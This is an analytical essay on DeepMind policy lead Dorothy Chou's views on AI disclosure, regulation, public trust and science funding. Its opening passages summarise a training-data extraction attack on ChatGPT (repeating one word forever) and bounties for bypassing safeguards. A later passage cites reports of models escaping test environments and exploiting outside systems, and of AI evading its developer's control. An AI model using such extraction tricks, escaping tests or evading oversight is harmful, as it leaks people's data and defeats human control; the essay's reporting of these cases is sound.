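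Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Chou's company, Google DeepMind, had run into this problem the year before. They found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and published 90 days later. OpenAI could block that request fairly easily, but the model had still memorised the text, and another request might extract it. A deadline can therefore work for a particular attack even when the underlying weakness needs years of research. There is less reason to wait for a fix before publishing findings of bias, because they give attackers little help and let users protect themselves.

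By 2025 AI bounties were common but uneven in coverage. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for finding ways around the safeguards on one of its systems. Google started a separate AI bounty programme that October, but excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and harmful content. It asked people to report those through its products instead. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that year for a standard reporting form, legal protection for testers acting in good faith, and a way to warn several developers at once, since one flaw often affects many models.

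State laws added a different kind of disclosure, in which companies report to governments. California generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe California's standard as high, limited mainly to incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or in which a model's deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such a rule doesn't help an outsider who finds that a chatbot gives worse answers to one ethnic group, which is close to Chou's original case.

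### First movers and the delayed paper

An audience member in Stockholm asked how Google and OpenAI balanced caution with staying at the forefront. Chou compared DeepMind to an elder sibling and said the first companies in a field set its norms. She said DeepMind tried to stay ahead "so that we can set those terms", and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and others on what those norms should be.

Her experience with Google's Transparency Report supports this, since other companies copied it. Some AI practices have spread in a similar way. Gianella said that developers had started red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, before anyone forced them to. SB 53 later required large developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks. But it is also convenient for a company to call being first responsible, and every competitor can give the same reason for going faster. ChatGPT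 is also awkward for Chou's argument, because OpenAI moved first with a popular chatbot and set an example of the early public release she had criticised.

Chou also described the present as a "proto-regulatory" period, in which companies decide what to share with governments before laws set the requirements. She said she and Gianella often dealt with people who could not explain how the internet works. Officials with so little technical knowledge need help but are also easy to influence. Gianella mentioned one remedy, the new government AI safety institutes, which do their own testing of AI models.

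Chou cited the delayed language-model paper as evidence of DeepMind's good conduct. In the Guardian she credited the delay to an internal review committee, which had resisted pressure to keep up with the rest of the industry. The publication record is consistent with her account, because DeepMind released the Gopher paper on 8 December 2021, the same day as the taxonomy of harms, in which Laura Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six groups. The shared date does not show how long Gopher was delayed or why, so the only support for the explanation is the company's word. Gopher was not strictly DeepMind's first language-model paper, because its researchers had published smaller models before. Chou presumably meant its first paper on a very large model, since Gopher has 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

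### Extinction risk

In Stockholm, Chen-Spellings asked whether companies had dealt with the extinction risk described in a famous open letter from 2023. She seems to have treated two documents as one. In March, Elon Musk signed a letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, Altman and DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

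Gianella answered by rejecting the choice between advancing AI and keeping it safe. He said that more capable models, together with research into how they work internally, would probably be safer too. This has not held up well as a general rule. By November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. More capable models may still help researchers with safety, but they can also do more damage when something goes wrong.

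Chen-Spellings then asked Chou about OpenAI's early release of ChatGPT, so Chou talked about release and policy and did not return to extinction. On Tech'ed Up, the subject had come up only when Niki Christoff joked about people becoming pets on robots' leashes, and Chou laughed. The Guardian article mentions the spread and misuse of AI and compares AI with nuclear power. It does not discuss extinction or AI escaping human control, although Chou's chief executive had signed the May statement less than three months earlier.

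Chou may have left this danger to DeepMind's scientists, or thought that bias and misinformation were easier to act on, so her silence does not show that she dismissed it. But her emphasis did differ from that of the laws that followed. SB 53 concentrates on catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, including those caused by AI that evades its developer's control. California's 2026 recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

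## Late 2024 to 2026: public trust and the funding of science

As leader of the Public Engagement Lab, Chou talked less about what the law should require of AI companies and more about whom the technology is for. An early example is "Renegotiating the social contract", an hour-long podcast episode recorded with Designing with AI before the November 2024 US presidential election. The title recalls her 2023 demand for a "real renegotiation" of the roles of scientists, companies and governments. Her idea of a public mandate is close to the social contract in political philosophy, the idea that a society's rules get their authority from the agreement of the people who live under them.

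No transcript of the episode has turned up, and the host's notes list its topics but not Chou's answers. The topics include making AI accessible to everyone, designing social change, pushback against diversity programmes, and what to do when people's needs seem to conflict with those of a business. The host thought public policy work was very similar to design, and saw many of the themes differently after the election.

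### Biotechnology's mistake

In mid-2026, on the Existential Hope podcast, Chou warned that AI companies were about to repeat a mistake the biotechnology industry made in engaging with the public. The Foresight Institute adds that the technology industry has never been good at talking to the people it builds for. Neither organisation's summary identifies the mistake or explains what Chou would do instead.

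She most likely meant genetically modified food in Europe, though this is a guess. In 1996, soybeans that the American company Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller began arriving in Europe, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Farmers and Monsanto benefited, but shoppers saw no gain for themselves. Supermarkets dropped modified ingredients within a few years, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The British government did not hold a national debate until 2003, which was too late to win the industry much goodwill. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half opposed ever growing such crops in Britain, though those who chose to respond were probably more hostile than average.

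In 1996, British supermarkets began selling a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, labelled as such and priced below ordinary purée. It sold well until the wider row over genetically modified food began. People seem to have minded the technology less when they could refuse it and benefited from it, which supports Chou's earlier argument that companies should seek consent before a technology spreads.

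AI chatbots are more like the purée than the soybeans, since people choose to use them. But many people also encounter AI because an employer, a bank or a hospital has adopted it, and they may not know it is there. Chou's warning applies better to these uses.

Surveys from 2025 give it some support. The Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while only 10% were more excited than concerned. In another Pew survey that year, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Public concern grew as chatbots became popular, which counts somewhat against Sandro Gianella's idea that companies can release AI first and earn acceptance through results.

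Americans distinguished between uses, however. Pew found that majorities favoured AI playing at least a small part in forecasting the weather and developing medicines. Chou's habit of talking about AlphaFold rather than chatbots therefore makes sense, and it also suits her employer. People have kept using AI products while worrying about them, so the surveys do not show a rejection like the one genetically modified food met in Europe.

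### Investors and the problems they choose

If the public most readily accepts AI in science and medicine, funding for that work matters. Chou had been interested in steering AI with money since at least 2023, when she told Tech'ed Up that investors and company boards affected the spread of AI faster than governments did. She called venture capitalists "the tip of the spear" and said she had become an angel investor because markets can push companies to behave more ethically.

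In Stockholm she argued that investors were choosing the wrong problems. She said Silicon Valley usually takes the path of least resistance and would get to "personalized soda drinks" before anything in health or climate. She asked whether investors wanted to throw money at another foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) or think about what AI should do for the world. Her latest investment was in carbon capture.

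Chou ended the panel with a story about a friend, one of the most technically able women at DeepMind, who had left to start an AI company for mental health. According to the Billion Dollar Moves transcript, the friend had a working product with paying customers. She spent a year approaching hundreds of venture capital firms, and none invested. Chou said that many men she knew were raising millions with "just words on a screen", and concluded that investors need to redefine what counts as a safe or good investment in AI.

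This is a single account from one side, and the investors may have had other reasons, such as the legal risks of treating mental illness or doubts about how large the company could become. Still, companies founded only by women receive roughly 2% of venture capital in both the United States and Europe. That figure does not show how much of the gap comes from prejudice, but it makes this less likely to be an isolated case.

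The story also weakens Chou's faith in investors as a force for change. Their speed is a disadvantage if they fund the wrong founders and problems. One remedy is to change who invests, which Chou tries to do by backing overlooked founders. Another is to change what investors gain from funding harder problems. In Stockholm she said policy should help direct money towards health and climate, partly by updating rules that some investors treat as a barrier. Nina Rawal, a life-science investor on the same panel, was more comfortable with those rules because they stop medical companies from launching products without considering the ethics.

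Chou seems to have developed the idea in a podcast interview that appeared by November 2024. EUVC's *Angel investing insights with Dorothy Chou* lists among its subjects the difficulty of investing in women's health, the power of public procurement, and partnerships between government and business in AI. Public procurement, or government buying, can give a company a market that private customers do not. Her two 2026 pieces on science funding go much further in this direction.

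### AlphaFold as a model to repeat

Both pieces accompany a Google programme. On 18 February 2026, Google (2026) announced that Google.org, its philanthropic arm, would run a $30 million competition for researchers, nonprofits and social enterprises using AI in science. Chou's essay with Zoë Brammer mentions the competition, so it appeared after that date, probably in the spring. The interview with Tom Kalil is probably from May 2026 or soon after, because it appears next to an 18 May announcement in *Insights*, Renaissance Philanthropy's list of articles.

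Kalil asked Chou whether AlphaFold was a stroke of luck. She said it had depended on three conditions that people could create in other fields.

The first was a clear measure of success. Since 1994 the organisers of a contest called CASP have sent research groups the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The groups predict the shapes, and the organisers compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, roughly as accurate as an experiment, so other scientists didn't have to rely on DeepMind's word that it had succeeded.

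The second was shared data, which the Protein Data Bank supplied, though scientists had built it for one another rather than for training AI. Chou's third condition was a research culture in which people are comfortable with long projects and ignore the boundaries between disciplines.

The third condition fits the scientists who filled the data bank better than DeepMind, which won the contest about four years after it started working on the problem. Chou also left out a condition that other laboratories would notice, the need for an employer that can pay a large team of specialists for years without any income from their work.

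Weather forecasting suggests that the first two conditions can recur. In Stockholm, Chou had mentioned DeepMind's progress with ten-day forecasts. DeepMind's GraphCast model learned from decades of weather records that a European intergovernmental centre had compiled and made public. Anyone can check its forecasts against the weather that follows.

The other fields she named to Renaissance Philanthropy were genomics, climate modelling, materials discovery and parts of neuroscience. These are less alike than her list implies. Researchers can test a climate model against the past, but they cannot check its forecast for 2080 until 2080. Genomics already has enormous public databases, but scientists often disagree about what a genetic difference does, so there may be no agreed answer to train or test against. Human genomes also belong to identifiable people, who may not want to share them with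 an AI company.

Data on this scale is also expensive. The American managers of the Protein Data Bank have estimated that repeating the experiments behind it would cost about $20 billion. In the essay, Chou and Brammer call on governments and philanthropists to build similar archives for genomics, materials and climate. Cheaper laboratory methods could reduce the cost, and some of the data already exists in scattered collections. Even so, Google's competition could pay for only a tiny part of such an archive.

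### From a prediction to a tested result

AlphaFold's example is also misleading in one respect, because researchers could check many of its predictions against structures they already had. With a new drug or battery material, someone has to make and test it. Chou told Kalil that each experiment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If an AI system proposed 100 promising molecules and a proper test of each cost $200,000, testing them all would cost $20 million, however little it cost to find them.

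Investors often call the stage between research and a saleable product the "valley of death", because so many projects run out of money there. Chou described it as a "reality gap" and argued that money alone would not close it. Computer scientists and experimental scientists need to partner before the predictions exist, while they can still decide together what to look for and how to test it. She said that universities and parts of the AI industry reward people for staying in simulation, where they control the variables and demonstrations look clean. AI agents could make the problem worse, because an early error can affect the design of an experiment and even decisions about patients.

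She also proposed a shared database of failed experiments, including the conditions in which they failed. This would save laboratories from repeating one another's mistakes and would give AI systems examples of what does not work, which published papers rarely contain. Getting people to contribute would be difficult, since a drug company that has spent $5 million on a failed project has little reason to spare its competitors the same expense. A failed experiment may also only mean that someone did it badly. Funders could make reporting failures a condition of their grants, but Chou did not suggest this in the interview.

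On the Existential Hope podcast, Chou asked why investment in biotechnology kept falling after DeepMind's Nobel Prize, and said this was not "rational or logical". The reality gap is part of the answer. Working out a protein's shape is an early step in finding a drug, and about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials still fail. An investor could admire AlphaFold and reasonably conclude that it had not yet changed clinical trials, the most expensive part of drug development.

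Some companies in the field still attract investment. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, created to build on AlphaFold, raised $600 million in March 2025. Fortune (2026) describes the deal as a sign of the market's appetite for AI in biotechnology. One company could raise this much while investment declines elsewhere, and the deal may even be part of the same trend if investors are concentrating their money on a few famous companies.

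### Who should carry the risk

Chou and Brammer propose addressing the shortage with blended finance, which combines government, philanthropic and private money so that each carries the risk it is suited to. They write that a science company often needs $5 million to $10 million just to show that its idea works, and that no single source of money is set up to provide it.

In the Kalil interview, Chou divided scientific work among funders by how long they can wait and how much uncertainty they can accept. She said governments should pay for shared data, basic infrastructure and training, because everyone benefits and no investor can capture the return. Philanthropists should pay for work that is too practical for a research grant but too uncertain for investors, including laboratory tests of AI predictions. Venture capitalists should invest when the scientific question is reasonably clear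 and the main task is to build a company around the answer.

She gives the example of a drug for a neglected tropical disease, which fits none of these neatly. Under blended finance, a government might pay for the basic data and a foundation for the first laboratory tests, but a company would still have little reason to manufacture the drug if patients could not afford it. The essay therefore recommends advance market commitments, in which funders promise to buy a product before it exists. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Chou and Brammer credit the scheme with saving an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020, though some of the children saved would presumably have received a vaccine eventually without it.

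Their main example of government taking the early risk is ARPA-E, an American agency that funds unproven energy technology. According to the essay in Renaissance Philanthropy's newsletter, the agency has invested about $2.9 billion since 2009, and its projects later attracted more than $7.6 billion from private investors. That is about $2.60 of private money for every public dollar. The essay's figure of just over 475 projects looks out of date, since the agency has counted more than 1,000.

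The ratio does not show that the grants caused the investment, because the agency picks promising projects that might have found backers anyway. Anna Goldstein and colleagues tested this more carefully in a 2020 article in Nature Energy, comparing 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 with similar clean-energy companies. The funded companies took out more patents, but they had no clear advantage over the wider group in raising venture capital, surviving or finding a buyer. Early public money may therefore produce more invention without getting companies across the valley of death. This supports Chou's demand for separate funding of the later stages, but it makes ARPA-E weaker evidence for blended finance than the essay suggests.

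Chou's harshest claim was that public funding has "largely abdicated" its role in recent years. There was good reason to worry about the United States, where the proposed 2026 federal budget would have cut science funding by $30.5 billion, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. That is about 850 times the money in Google's competition, and the Review argues that philanthropy cannot replace government funding. But Congress rejected most of the cuts in early 2026.

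Governments were also starting the kind of programmes Chou wanted. In November 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) had complained in an essay for policymakers and funders that no country had a comprehensive strategy for AI in science. A year later, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up research with AI. The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) records a meeting about it with universities and science philanthropists on 18 February, the day Google launched its competition. In Britain, the science ministry worked with Renaissance Philanthropy in late 2025 on a call for proposals for AI datasets. "Abdicated" is therefore too strong, although a new AI programme does not help a laboratory that has lost its ordinary grant.

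The order in which funders take risks is also less fixed than Chou's scheme implies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes a long tradition in which philanthropists try out a way of organising research and the government then expands it. In those cases private donors took the first risk. Chou's scheme works better as a check that somebody is covering each stage than as a rule about who should go first.

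### Who gains from public data

A reader raised the most serious objection in a comment beneath the essay. The public paid for much of the data behind AlphaFold, but Alphabet owns much of what followed. The reader argued that the gains "compound at the private layer", and that Chou and Brammer's phrase "return on innovation" avoids the word "enclosure", the historical term for turning common land into private property. The economist Mariana Mazzucato similarly argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments take the early risks of new technology while companies keep most of the rewards. Chou told Kalil that the state has historically been a "lead risk-taker for public good", but did not add that companies keep most of the rewards.

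The comparison with enclosure is imperfect, because DeepMind's use of the data bank left it intact for everyone else. DeepMind also published AlphaFold 2's code and predicted structures, and lets companies use the structures commercially. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold, according to *Google.org's $20 million fund for AI and science* (Johnson, 2024), the announcement of an earlier Google programme. The public has therefore received something valuable for its investment, even if it owns no share in the result.

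AlphaFold 3 strengthens the objection. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced this more powerful version in May 2024 and at first withheld the code. They released it six months later, but academics had to apply for the model's weights and could not use them commercially, while Isomorphic could use the system to design drugs for sale. A company is entitled to keep some of its work private, but AlphaFold 3 shows that later versions of a system may not be open even if the first one was.

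Chou and Brammer's proposals would not prevent this. They want public datasets to carry permissive licences so that start-ups can easily build products on them, but such licences also let the largest companies use the data without sharing anything in return. A funder worried about enclosure could require companies to publish improvements, sell resulting medicines at an affordable price or pay a royalty. The reader preferred to put the intellectual property in common ownership and license it to a commercial operator. All of these options would deter some investors.

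In the interview, Chou mentioned arrangements that return some of the gains to funders. With a recoverable grant, the recipient repays the money if the project succeeds. A revenue-based arrangement gives the funder a share of sales. These could let a foundation pay for more research, but the public would get a return only if a public body held the right to the money or the funder had promised to spend it for the public's benefit.

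Chou's employer, Google, stood to gain from her argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Open scientific data is useful to any company that trains AI, and few companies are better placed to use it than Google. The competition later grew to $36 million. Google.org's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with the power of AI* names 17 winning projects, which makes the average award about $2.1 million. Winners can also get credits for Google's cloud computing service and six months of help from its staff, and laboratories that build their systems on that service may become paying customers. Google.org also supports a survey of AI in research that Kalil's organisation is conducting, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI’s Role in Scientific Discovery*.

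The winners match much of what she asked for. The Allen Institute, which is designing DNA sequences to reach vulnerable brain cells, plans to share every model, sequence and result. The University of Pittsburgh will go beyond prediction and test its candidates for heart repair in lab-grown human hearts. Other winners are studying storms across Africa and how African patients' genes affect their response to drugs, subjects that venture capitalists would be unlikely to fund.

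The public had a much smaller role in Chou's plan for choosing the problems. She told Kalil that a good "grand challenge" needs a question suited to AI, scientists willing to share data, and an affordable way to test the answer. Her criteria do not include patients or taxpayers, although she had argued in 2023 that companies should not impose technology on society. Some funders were considering a larger role for the public. Civic Science Fellows (2026) describes a meeting in New York that spring about how philanthropy could help everyone "shape and benefit from" science and technology. Chou's funding proposals deal mainly with the benefits. A patients' group could reasonably ask for a vote on which diseases come first.
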